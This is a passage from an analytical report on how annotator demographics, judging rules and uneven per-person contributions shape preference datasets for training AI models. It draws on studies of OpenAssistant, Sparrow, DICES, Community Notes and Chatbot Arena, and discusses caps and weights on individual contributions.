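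Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, that ratio would mean about 26% of men did. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

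Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison and trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and emotional awareness.

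- Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

All three differences were statistically significant when Ali and colleagues combined the results from the seven models. This is direct evidence that the make-up of an annotator pool can affect a trained model's behaviour, at least when the topic is gender and the groups are kept separate.

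The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black and conservative participants gave the original answers higher ratings for it, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. A model may learn less from people who approve of most answers. GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness may also be closer to that of White and liberal participants. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with it 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Ali and colleagues did not ask each group to rate the model trained on its own ratings, so the experiment can't show which model served each group better.

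They also varied how they processed the ratings, usually with larger effects. The table compares the differences in toxicity.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| Average rating instead of the majority's | 0.071 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
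| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a model generate several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Ali and colleagues compared it with DPO on data that combined toxicity with emotional awareness, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Some of these differences probably reflect the amount of data. Keeping all the ratings gave 5,475 labels for toxicity, while a majority vote gave one for each of the 1,761 answers. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did about the other qualities, keeping only unanimous ratings would have left about 260 answers. The binary scale also dropped every neutral rating. The fairest comparison is between averages and majority votes, because both give one label per answer. Training on averages reduced toxicity by 0.229 relative to the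 untrained models, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. This suggests that majority voting discards useful information, such as that one of the three raters found an answer very toxic.

However, a method could reduce toxicity without improving representation, by giving more weight to whoever objects most strongly, whether or not most people share their view. The experiment shows that the aggregation method matters, but not which method treats the groups most fairly.

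Training on the full set of toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's ratings and men's. The judgments that raters shared therefore seem to have changed the models much more than the differences between men and women did. All seven models were "uncensored", with their usual restraints weakened or removed, so their output contained plenty of toxicity that nearly everyone would dislike. Women also agreed with each other no more than men did, and agreement within both groups was fairly low (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so neither group had a single view for a model to learn.

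### OpenAssistant's political test

Kilcher and colleagues tried to measure the values of a model trained on OpenAssistant's data. They gave it some of the political orientation tests, including the Political Compass, that the researcher David Rozado had earlier given to ChatGPT. They asked each question several times and took the most common answer. The model appeared "more balanced and varied in its political leanings than ChatGPT", though they stress that these results were very preliminary.

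The test gives little evidence about the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues compared the model only with ChatGPT, not with the language model they had started from, so their own data may not have caused the difference. They also did not compare the results with the volunteers' politics. A balanced model could come from a politically balanced pool, or from a one-sided pool that followed the guidelines, which asked anyone writing a reply about a matter of opinion to present at least two common viewpoints.

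A political test can also make an inconsistent model look moderate. A model that agreed with left-wing and right-wing statements at random would score near the centre, and recording only the most common of several answers hides how much they varied. To learn whether the volunteers' politics had affected the model, the project would have needed to ask volunteers about their politics, then train the same starting model separately on the contributions of left-wing and right-wing volunteers.

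### What the model learned earlier

Some of a model's values may not come from its annotators. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone ranks its answers, and the reward model usually begins as a language model too. Kilcher and colleagues made theirs by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. When a prompt is unlike any in the rankings, the score presumably depends heavily on associations learned from that earlier text.

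Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, argue that earlier training explains why models match some groups' judgements better than others'. They had four small Llama and Qwen models rate posts for violence, hate speech, unacceptability or offensiveness, then compared the ratings with those of human annotators in four datasets. They analysed demographic groups only in the offensiveness dataset, because it was the only one with a balanced mix of annotators.

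1. For each human rating, they calculated how far the model's probabilities were from it. A confident mistake counted for more than an uncertain one.
2. They summarised each annotator by the quartiles of these distances. They summarised each model in the same way, using only cases in which it had chosen a rating that no human gave.
3. They sorted the annotators by how similar their summaries were to the model's, and calculated what share of each demographic group fell in the most similar quarter. If similarity were unrelated to group, each share would be about 25%.

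Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the dataset. When Lai and colleagues built the models' summaries from the other three datasets, this group had the smallest share in the nearest quarter for every model, at about 21% to 22%. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the largest share, at about 28% to 29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more annotators from a group is not enough to make models agree with it. They suggest that early training texts underrepresent Sub-Saharan African views of what is offensive. If so, more diverse annotators alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

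This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The group had 169 members, only two more than the next largest, so it did not dominate the pool. About 36 of them were in the nearest quarter, compared with 42 under an even spread, and chance could easily produce that shortfall. The pattern recurred across models and datasets, but the same 169 people appeared each time, so the results are not independent. Lai and colleagues showed that the similarity scores as a whole differed from random ones, but did not test whether this group differed from the others. When they built the summaries from the offensiveness dataset itself, the group's share ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

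Lai and colleagues also used existing models without training them on these annotators' judgements, so the number of young African men in the dataset could not have affected the models. Their results do not rule out that a model would learn a great deal from African annotators if it were trained on their judgements, as Ali and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The explanation from early training is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

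Earlier model training can also limit what annotators can express. Ali and colleagues cite a finding from the Community Alignment dataset paper that 21 leading models showed much less variety in their preferences than people in five countries. If a project draws its candidate answers from such models, even a perfectly balanced pool of annotators will choose among answers that reflect a narrow range of values. OpenAssistant largely avoided this problem because people wrote most of its replies, though those people came from the same skewed pool.

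### How much a better pool could change

Balancing men and women in OpenAssistant's pool would probably change the model's average behaviour only slightly. Models trained only on women's ratings and only on men's differed by 0.035 in toxicity, and moving from 89.1% male to 50% is about 39% of the change from an all-male pool to an all-female one. If the effect grew in proportion, toxicity would fall by about 0.014, a sixth of the gain from keeping all the ratings instead of the majority's. This estimate is rough because OpenAssistant's prompts cover far more than gender, and men and women may differ less on most of them.

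A small average change could still hide large changes on particular questions. Suppose men choose the blunt reply 55% of the time and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. A pool that is 89.1% male would then choose it 52.8% of the time, and an evenly divided pool 45% of the time. After taking the majority of three votes and training with β = 0.1, an assistant that was initially equally likely to give either reply would be blunt about 84% of the time with the first pool and 5% of the time with the second. If everyone else chose the blunt reply 53% of the time, both pools would favour it, and rebalancing would make much less difference. Rebalancing therefore matters most for questions on which opinion is close and the groups favour different replies.

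## Constraining topics and judging rules

A project that cannot change who its annotators are can still limit how much their tastes affect the data. It can set the topics of conversation or give annotators rules to apply instead of their own opinions. The data then depends less on the annotators and more on whoever chose the topics or wrote the rules.

### A random Wikipedia page

Kilcher and colleagues briefly suggest that more constrained conversations, such as ones whose topic is set by a random Wikipedia page, could reduce the influence of OpenAssistant's skewed pool of contributors. They don't report testing this, so the evidence has to come from projects that imposed constraints for other reasons.

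A random page would stop volunteers from choosing the topic, so someone who loves tabletop games could no longer fill the dataset with prompts about them. But a volunteer who drew the page on Gouda cheese would still have to write a prompt, and might ask how the cheese ages, where to buy it cheaply, or for a limerick about it. Other volunteers would then write and rank the replies as before. The support that a dataset records for a style of answer is

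recorded support = Σ (topic's share of the data × support for the style on that topic)

and the random page changes only the first factor. This would help if groups seemed to disagree only because they asked about different things, which is one possible explanation of HUMAINE's age gap. If young men prefer blunter answers than other people do on every topic, changing the topics won't help.

Random pages would also poorly represent what people ask an assistant. A uniform draw gives an article that hardly anyone reads the same chance as the article on diabetes, and few people who want help with a cover letter would start from an encyclopaedia entry. If requests for personal advice made up 20% of users' prompts, 5% of volunteers' own prompts and 1% of prompts based on random pages, the draw would widen the shortfall from 15 percentage points to 19. OpenAssistant's organisers had asked volunteers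 for questions that reflect real-life needs, which is closer to what an assistant has to handle.

Wikipedia's editors decide which subjects get an article, and even by Hill and Shaw's corrected estimate, about five out of six editors in 2008 were men. Drawing topics from Wikipedia would partly replace the interests of one mostly male group with those of another, though a far larger one.

The proposal might appear to work better than it does. Groups differ little on questions that come close to having a right answer, and encyclopaedia topics would probably produce more of these questions and fewer about family, money or politics. The rankings would then depend less on who made them, but the reward model would learn little about the subjects where the make-up of the annotator pool matters most.

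### Assigned topics in *Wizard of Wikipedia*

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018) describes a dataset of conversations that resembles the proposal. Crowdworkers supplied its 1,365 topics, each linked to a Wikipedia article. The topics ranged from commuting to Arnold Schwarzenegger, according to *BotsTalk* (2022), which reuses the dataset. In each conversation, one person played a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard. Before each turn, the wizard could read the opening of the topic's article and the first paragraphs of seven other articles retrieved by a search system. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) reports that the dataset contains over 18,000 conversations.

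In the original design, one of the two speakers picked the topic of each conversation, although *BotsTalk* describes it as randomly chosen. Crowdworkers' interests therefore influenced both the list of topics and the choice from it. A fixed list still gave the makers some control. For example, they kept 58 topics out of the training data to test models on unseen subjects.

Unlike a random page alone, the design also constrained the answers. Wizards who relied on the articles passed on what Wikipedia's editors had chosen to include, though wizards could also reply without using any of the text.

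None of this shows whether assigned topics reduce differences between demographic groups. *ACUTE-EVAL* notes that the original evaluation tested only how engaging the models were. People did hold thousands of conversations on listed topics for the project, but unpaid volunteers might be less willing. Writing prompts was an especially popular task at OpenAssistant, and assigning a random page would remove much of the freedom from it. In the survey, 41% of respondents already agreed that the tasks were repetitive.

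### The lottery and random tasks

OpenAssistant had its own constraints, including a lottery that chose which prompts would become conversations. Kilcher and colleagues introduced it to control the flow of new prompts, not to correct a bias. A random draw from a skewed collection is on average just as skewed, so if 40% of the waiting prompts are about programming, about 40% of the prompts drawn will be too. Because the lottery drew prompts rather than people, a volunteer who wrote 100 prompts had 100 chances of being selected.

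Volunteers also reviewed each prompt before it could grow into a conversation. Among other things, they judged whether it was spam, which for an opening prompt included anything unlikely to start a conversation with an assistant. This was a sensible way to remove junk, but reviewers might also have rejected requests that seemed odd to a young programmer and would have seemed normal to someone else.

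The random task option also did little to limit self-selection, because it set only the type of work, and volunteers could choose a type themselves instead. They could also skip messages they did not want to answer. Under the published settings, the software halted the whole conversation if more than 25 people skipped a message. Starting conversations from random Wikipedia pages would probably have run into the same problem, because those on subjects that bored the existing volunteers could have stalled.

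### OpenAssistant's ranking guidelines

The organisers came closest to constraining judgements in their written guidelines. They told rankers to read every reply, to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not to rank replies by personal beliefs or by length. Rankers were to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings, were hard to read or buried the answer in superfluous detail. They were to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.

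Some of these instructions would lead any ranker to the same choice. If one reply gives the right boiling point of water and the other gives the wrong one, a ranker's age and gender should hardly matter. Rankers are much less likely to agree when told to prefer the more helpful reply, because people understand "helpful" differently, and a rule against using personal beliefs does not specify which meaning to use.

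The project also merged the volunteers' rankings by a voting method, as if they were opinions. A disagreement could mean that someone had misapplied the rules, that the rules were unclear, or that the volunteers were expressing preferences and sincerely differed. The published ranks don't show which happened.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset makers should choose openly between descriptive and prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher studying what people find hateful needs. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply one belief, set out in guidelines, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs these to enforce its content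 policy. They warn that a dataset made without a clear choice neither records an interpretable range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently.

They tested how much the instructions matter by having 60 British crowdworkers label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts came from an older dataset, and they chose only those that had split its three annotators two to one. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20, and all the groups saw the same posts in the same order.

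1. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful.
2. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and disregarding their own feelings.
3. The control group answered the same question with only a short definition: the post had to be abusive and target a protected group or its members.

Agreement can be high by chance if most labels are the same, so the researchers also reported Fleiss' kappa, which is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two figures.

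| Group | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people given only a brief definition rely on their own views. OpenAssistant's guidelines were longer than the definition but hardly more specific on matters of taste, so they may have had little effect on those judgments.

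Röttger and colleagues recruited ten men and ten women for each group, expecting men and women to disagree, but they report only overall agreement. This still limits how far apart men and women could have been, if the percentages count pairs of annotators who gave the same label, as is usual with this kappa. If all ten men disagreed with all ten women on a post, 100 of the 190 possible pairs, or 53%, would disagree. In the prescriptive group 6.3% of pairs disagreed, so the average gap between men and women on a post was at most 6.3/53, or about 12 percentage points. In the descriptive group the gap could have been as high as 50 points, but it might also have been below 12, so the experiment does not show that rules reduced it.

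Rules also do not entirely remove the influence of annotators' views. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

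### Who writes the rules

A judging rule can make a dataset depend less on who the annotators are while moving it further from what people want. In an earlier example, men preferred a blunt reply 60% of the time and everyone else 40%, so the blunt reply won 57.8% of single votes in a pool that was 89.1% male and 50% in a balanced one. Suppose the target population is also half male, and the organisers tell rankers to penalise superfluous detail. If that rule settles three quarters of the comparisons in favour of bluntness and leaves the rest to taste, the blunt reply wins about 89.5% of votes in the mostly male pool and 87.5% in the balanced one. The gap between the pools shrinks from 7.8 points to about 2, but both results are further from the target population's 50%.

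- Men now choose the blunt reply 0.75 + 0.25 × 60% = 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 85% of the time.
- The mostly male pool chooses it 89.5% of the time and a balanced pool 87.5%, so the error from the skewed pool falls from 7.8 points to 2.
- But the target population would have chosen it only 50% of the time, so even the balanced pool's data is now 37.5 points away from people's own preferences.

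The rule helps if the project has good reason to want concise answers, because it makes annotators apply that standard more consistently. But if the dataset is meant to record what people like, the rule replaces a small error with a large one. High agreement would not reveal the problem, since annotators may all be applying the rule correctly.

OpenAssistant's organisers wanted replies to be polite, friendly, concise and aware of safety, and they banned text that broke the law of Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States or the volunteer's own country. These rules applied to volunteers writing in any of the 35 languages. The organisers' choices may be reasonable, but people elsewhere might have made different ones. Kilcher and colleagues report that their trained models followed the guidelines closely, so these choices seem to have influenced the assistant's replies.

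Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read and dispute them, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A preference shared by most annotators may never be written down. OpenAssistant invited volunteers to rate each guideline in a survey or propose changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was more open than most companies' procedures, but the people best placed to change the rules were existing community members, probably the programmers among them.

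### Sparrow's separate rules

DeepMind tried a more detailed set of rules for Sparrow, an assistant that could search the internet for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good conversation into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body. A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one model to predict these judgements and another to predict which replies raters preferred, then used both to train Sparrow.

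To test whether specific rules help, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap.

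Training on specific rules also made better use of the data. A model trained to judge one named rule at a time was better at detecting whether a conversation broke any rule than a model trained only to label conversations safe or unsafe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first model scored 0.85 and the second 0.77. With half the training data, the first still scored 0.81, while the second fell to 0.69.

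Some of the agreement probably came from how DeepMind selected and trained the raters. They practised on five to ten examples that came with the researchers' answers and explanations. For rule judgements, the researchers kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. All the raters were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with a university degree. DeepMind reported that 54% were female and 81% were white. The agreement scores combine all raters, so they do not show whether the specific rules reduced differences between men and women or between other groups.

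Rules also left much to raters' judgement. Agreement was low on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions (small, indirect expressions of prejudice). When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. In the separate preference task, raters still chose the reply they liked best, so their tastes continued to influence the assistant. Agreement on that task was 0.44. Many of these raters had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes preferred replies that broke them.

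A rule that applies to single conversations can also miss a bias that appears only across many. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet training increased its tendency to give stereotyped answers. On one test of assumptions about gender and occupation, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is an even balance and 1 means every answer reinforces the stereotype.

Glaese and colleagues say they drew the rules from research on harmful language and from consultation with experts, including a lawyer at the company for the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. They call for users and affected groups to have a say in future, and warn that the same method could be used just as easily to enforce harmful rules. Because the rules are separate, a developer can change how much each one counts without collecting the judgements again.

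### Many raters, the same conversations

For the DICES dataset, a team led by Google researchers constrained what annotators saw but did not try to make them agree. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes differences between raters as something to study, not a bias to remove by default. The team took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 Americans each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350. After the team removed 19 raters for poor work, 57 women and 47 men remained, from five racial and ethnic groups and three age groups.

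Everyone rated the same replies in 350 conversations, so differences between groups could not come from what they had asked or which answers they had seen, as they might have in PRISM and HUMAINE. A few prolific raters could not dominate either, because everyone rated the same number of conversations.

The large number of raters matters too. With three raters per conversation, as in OpenAssistant's rankings, nobody could compare men with women on a particular reply. With 57 women and 47 men, the standard error of the difference on one conversation is at most

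√(0.25/57 + 0.25/47) ≈ 0.10

so a gap of about 20 points would stand out from chance, and smaller gaps could emerge over many conversations. The data already shows that some groups are more united than others. White raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other groups on two of the three measures, Latino raters did so on the third, and multiracial raters agreed less. These figures describe unity within groups, however, and two united groups could hold the same opinion or opposite ones.

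For a second set, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Each rater saw only some of them, so the ratings are harder to compare. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models can predict people's answers, gives an example from this set. A user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. One rater might see an ordinary remark, while another might see a cold response to someone who could be in distress.

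DICES also shows how much labels can depend on whether the rule-writers or the crowd decide. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict on the 350 conversations with labels from Google's safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. The two disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts found the reply unsafe and the crowd found it safe in 30%, and the reverse was true in only 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that ordinary raters missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard than most people want. A rule that made every rater judge as the experts do would change about a third of the labels in a dataset of this kind, probably more than any plausible change in the balance of men and women would.

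## Balancing how much each person contributes

Under OpenAssistant's lottery and guidelines, volunteers could do as much or as little work as they liked. A project can instead limit how much any one person's work counts, either during data collection or during training. This corrects only the bias from some people contributing more than others, not the bias from who the annotators are.

In the earlier invented example, 50 heavy contributors made 1,000 comparisons each and chose style A 80% of the time, while 950 others made 20 each and chose it 50% of the time. The average rate of choosing A across people is 51.5%, but A was chosen in 71.7% of the dataset's comparisons.

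| Method | Comparisons used | Preference for A | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 69,000 | 71.7% | 95 |
| Cap of 100 per person, or a random 100 from each heavy contributor | 24,000 | 56.3% | 655 |
| Quota of 20 per person | 20,000 | 51.5% | 1,000 |
| Quota of 100 per person, dropping anyone who stops early | 5,000 | 80.0% | 50 |
| Less active people served first, until the project has 30,000 | 30,000 | 61.0% | 321 |
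| Each comparison weighted by 1/n | 69,000 | 51.5% | 1,000 |

### Limits during collection

A hard cap stops each person after a set number of comparisons. With a cap of 100, the heavy contributors supply 5,000 comparisons and everyone else still supplies 19,000. Of the 24,000 total, 13,500 (4,000 + 9,500) favour A, or 56.3%. Some bias remains because the heavy contributors are 5% of the people but still supply 21% of the data.

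A cap also sets a minimum for the effective number of contributors. If no person's number of comparisons, n, exceeds T, the sum of n² is at most T times the sum of n, so the effective number is at least the total number of comparisons divided by T. With 24,000 comparisons and a cap of 100, that minimum is 240.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, collected on a website where users typed a prompt, saw two images and picked the one they liked better. The site limited each user to 1,000 interactions and raised the limit periodically. The paper lists this cap among its measures against misuse. The cap was loose, since the training data contains 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. If the limit had stayed at 1,000, with one comparison per interaction, the effective number of users would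 have been at least 584, but because the limit rose, that minimum isn't guaranteed.

The dataset's test data is much better balanced. Kirstain and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, each by a different user, took one comparison for each prompt, and divided the comparisons between a validation set and a test set, so no user could count more than once in the accuracy score. In training, they gave every prompt equal weight, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, but did not balance users. They also split the data by prompt, not by user, so the same user could appear in both the training and the test data.

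A fixed quota requires the same amount from everyone. PRISM, for example, asked each participant for six conversations. Quotas suit paid studies, where organisers can withhold payment from people who stop early. With volunteers, a quota can easily backfire. If the project in the example asked for 100 comparisons each and discarded incomplete sets, only the 50 heavy contributors would remain, and the preference for A would rise to 80%. A quota of 20 would equalise contributions, but only because everyone in the example happens to make at least 20 comparisons.

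A gentler option is to offer scarce tasks first to the people who have done the least. If the project needs only 30,000 comparisons, the 950 less active people make their 19,000, and the heavy contributors share the remaining 11,000, or 220 each. This works like a cap that adjusts to how much data the project needs, and the share of comparisons favoring A falls to 61%. Collection is somewhat slower, because tasks have to wait for occasional visitors while more active contributors have nothing to do.

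Without such a rule, scarce tasks may go mostly to the keenest people. *Kilonova Seekers* (2024) describes a project in which volunteers help astronomers search for short-lived events in the sky. During a period when the organisers uploaded new data at noon each day, the most active volunteers did most of their work right after the upload. OpenAssistant gave people random tasks without considering who had done least. Kilcher and colleagues also considered perks for veterans, which would have favoured the most active people.

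### Corrections after collection

A project that has already collected uneven data can subsample it, for instance by keeping a random 100 comparisons from each heavy contributor. In the example, this gives the same result as a cap of 100. It leaves out 45,000 completed comparisons, but the project can reverse the decision later, or draw several samples and check whether the results agree.

Which 100 comparisons it keeps from each person could matter. The first 100 may all come from the project's early weeks, when the prompts covered different subjects, whereas a random 100 preserves the range of a person's work. But if long spells of stressful rating change people's judgement, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise, the earliest comparisons may be closest to their original preferences.

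Weighting keeps all the data. If a person made n comparisons, each gets a weight of 1/n, so everyone's weights add up to one. The reward model's loss becomes

loss = Σ over people (1/n) × Σ over that person's comparisons log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

In the example, the lead of style A falls from 0.93 to 0.06. The cap of 100 would leave it at 0.25.

Though 1/n weights discard nothing, they add less information than one might hope. A comparison by one of the less active people now counts 50 times as much as one by a heavy contributor, so the result rests mostly on the 19,000 comparisons that the less active people made. The formula for the effective number of contributors also works for comparisons, using each comparison's weight in place of n:

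1,000² / (50,000 × (1/1,000)² + 19,000 × (1/20)²) = 1,000,000 / 47.55 ≈ 21,000

The 69,000 weighted comparisons therefore measure the average preference about as precisely as 21,000 equally weighted ones would, which is barely better than a quota of 20. The heavy contributors' extra comparisons may still be useful for training a reward model, since they cover more prompts and answers.

The weights also give a lot of influence to people who hardly took part. Suppose another 1,000 visitors each make one comparison, clicking at random. They supply 1.4% of the comparisons but receive half the total weight, which would halve the measured lead of whichever style people prefer. A compromise is to weight each comparison by 100/n if the person made n comparisons and n is more than 100, and by 1 otherwise. This gives the same 56.3% as the cap without discarding anything, and the random visitors would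 receive 4% of the weight.

None of these methods can add opinions that nobody recorded. If only heavy contributors judge answers about tabletop games, balancing reduces how much the reward model learns about the subject, but what it learns still comes from those contributors. The methods also require a record of who made each judgement, which OpenAssistant's published rankings lack.

### How low to set a cap

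Researchers have studied caps on individual contributions most closely in work on differential privacy, a method of publishing results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. The method adds random noise, and it needs more noise when each person can contribute more data. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) analyses how to choose a cap given this effect.

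Their simplest case is a total, such as the number of films that all the users of a website have rated. If x is the number a person rated, T is the cap, and ε is the privacy setting (smaller values are more private), the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, x − T)

The first term is the noise and the second is the data lost to the cap. Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise but recovers one rating from each person still above the cap. The best cap therefore leaves about 1/ε people above it. In the 1,000-person example, a count of the comparisons would be most accurate with no cap if 1/ε = 10, because lowering the cap from 1,000 to 999 would lose 50 comparisons and reduce the noise by only 10. If 1/ε = 100, the best cap would be 20.

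Amin and colleagues tested caps on how much each person contributes, using 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. A common rule of thumb sets the cap at the median contribution, but neither the median nor the 95th percentile worked well at every privacy setting.

Their bound on a trained model's error has three parts: the bias the cap introduces, the chance error from having fewer examples, and the privacy noise. The bias disappears if everyone's data is alike, and their bound on the bias grows with the share of the data the cap removes. In simulations with very uneven contributions, the best cap affected only two to eight people.

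That last result is poor guidance for a preference dataset, because Amin and colleagues measure bias against the uncapped data, in which heavy contributors count in full. By that measure, a cap under-represents active users. If the target is a population of people who should count equally, the uncapped data is already biased towards active users, and lowering the cap usually brings it closer to the target. An ordinary reward model also has no privacy noise, but the chance error still applies. The trade-off for preference data is therefore between a high cap, which over-represents heavy contributors, and a low cap, which leaves too little data.

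The next table shows this trade-off in the 1,000-person example. The chance error is the standard error from randomness in individual choices, with the 1,000 people held fixed.

| Cap | Comparisons kept | Gap from the average person's preference | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69,000 | 20.2 points | 0.16 points |
| 200 | 29,000 | 8.8 points | 0.27 points |
| 100 | 24,000 | 4.8 points | 0.31 points |
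| 50 | 21,500 | 2.0 points | 0.33 points |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.35 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.70 points |

A cap of 20 is best here, and a lower cap only wastes data. In real datasets, contributions tail off gradually, so the best cap is rarely this obvious.

The chance errors are tiny compared with the gap. For this average, a cap of 20 would beat no cap if the heavy contributors' preference for A differed from everyone else's by more than about 0.4 points. But a reward model also has to learn about rare subjects. On a topic that makes up 1% of everyone's comparisons, the chance errors are ten times as large, so the cap would help only if the heavy contributors differed by more than about 4 points. A project could reasonably use a low cap for general matters such as tone, and a higher cap or none for topics with little data.

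Later work on privacy has refined the choice, but it remains difficult. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds how to limit the number of contributions, their values, or both to minimize the worst-case error when nothing is known about how the data is distributed. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the trade-off as a practical problem, because a strict cap removes what may be the most unusual or interesting data.

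### How much a few people can change

The closest measurement of how heavy contributors affect a result comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm displays a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past find it helpful. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, about 20% of whom supplied 80% of the ratings.

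Nudo and colleagues estimated each rater's political leaning from whether they tended to support notes critical of Republicans' or Democrats' posts. Raters overall leaned very slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth leaned mostly Republican and divided more sharply into two camps. Some of the sharper division could be a measurement effect, because a leaning estimated from a few dozen ratings is less precise than one estimated from thousands. The most active raters also kept returning to posts by the same people.

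The algorithm and the data are public, so Nudo and colleagues could rerun the algorithm without the most active raters. Removing the top 10 caused 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes (3%) to lose that status. Removing up to 10,000 had a larger effect. They report 10,000 as about 0.007% of all raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%.

Nudo and colleagues report no comparison with removing the same number of ratings at random, so it is unclear how much of the change came from losing the heavy raters' opinions and how much from having fewer ratings. Still, removing a handful of people's ratings changed the output of an algorithm designed to require agreement across political divides. They suggest future research could examine capping individual activity or giving the most active raters less weight.

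A ranking can be fragile even if no one contributes many votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader on Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena). Its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' Bradley-Terry scores, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to check whether the leader changes.

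Removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes and the top two models were nearly tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games was also enough to change the top team. A cap on votes per person would not help much, because any two visitors could cast two votes. The result is better evidence that a narrow lead means little than that a few people control the leaderboard.

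Deliberate manipulation takes more votes but is also plausible. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues, who found that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Arena's ranking. They also cite a study by Zhao and colleagues, in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Neither the Community Notes study nor the leaderboard study compared a reward model trained on balanced data with one trained on unbalanced data, so they do not show how much balancing would change an assistant. A fair experiment would train both models on the same number of comparisons, because a cap that shrinks the dataset could make a reward model worse even if it removed a real bias. The test data should count each person once, as Pick-a-Pic's does. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on new annotators and suggest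 doing so during collection, which would let a project tighten its cap before the dataset was complete.

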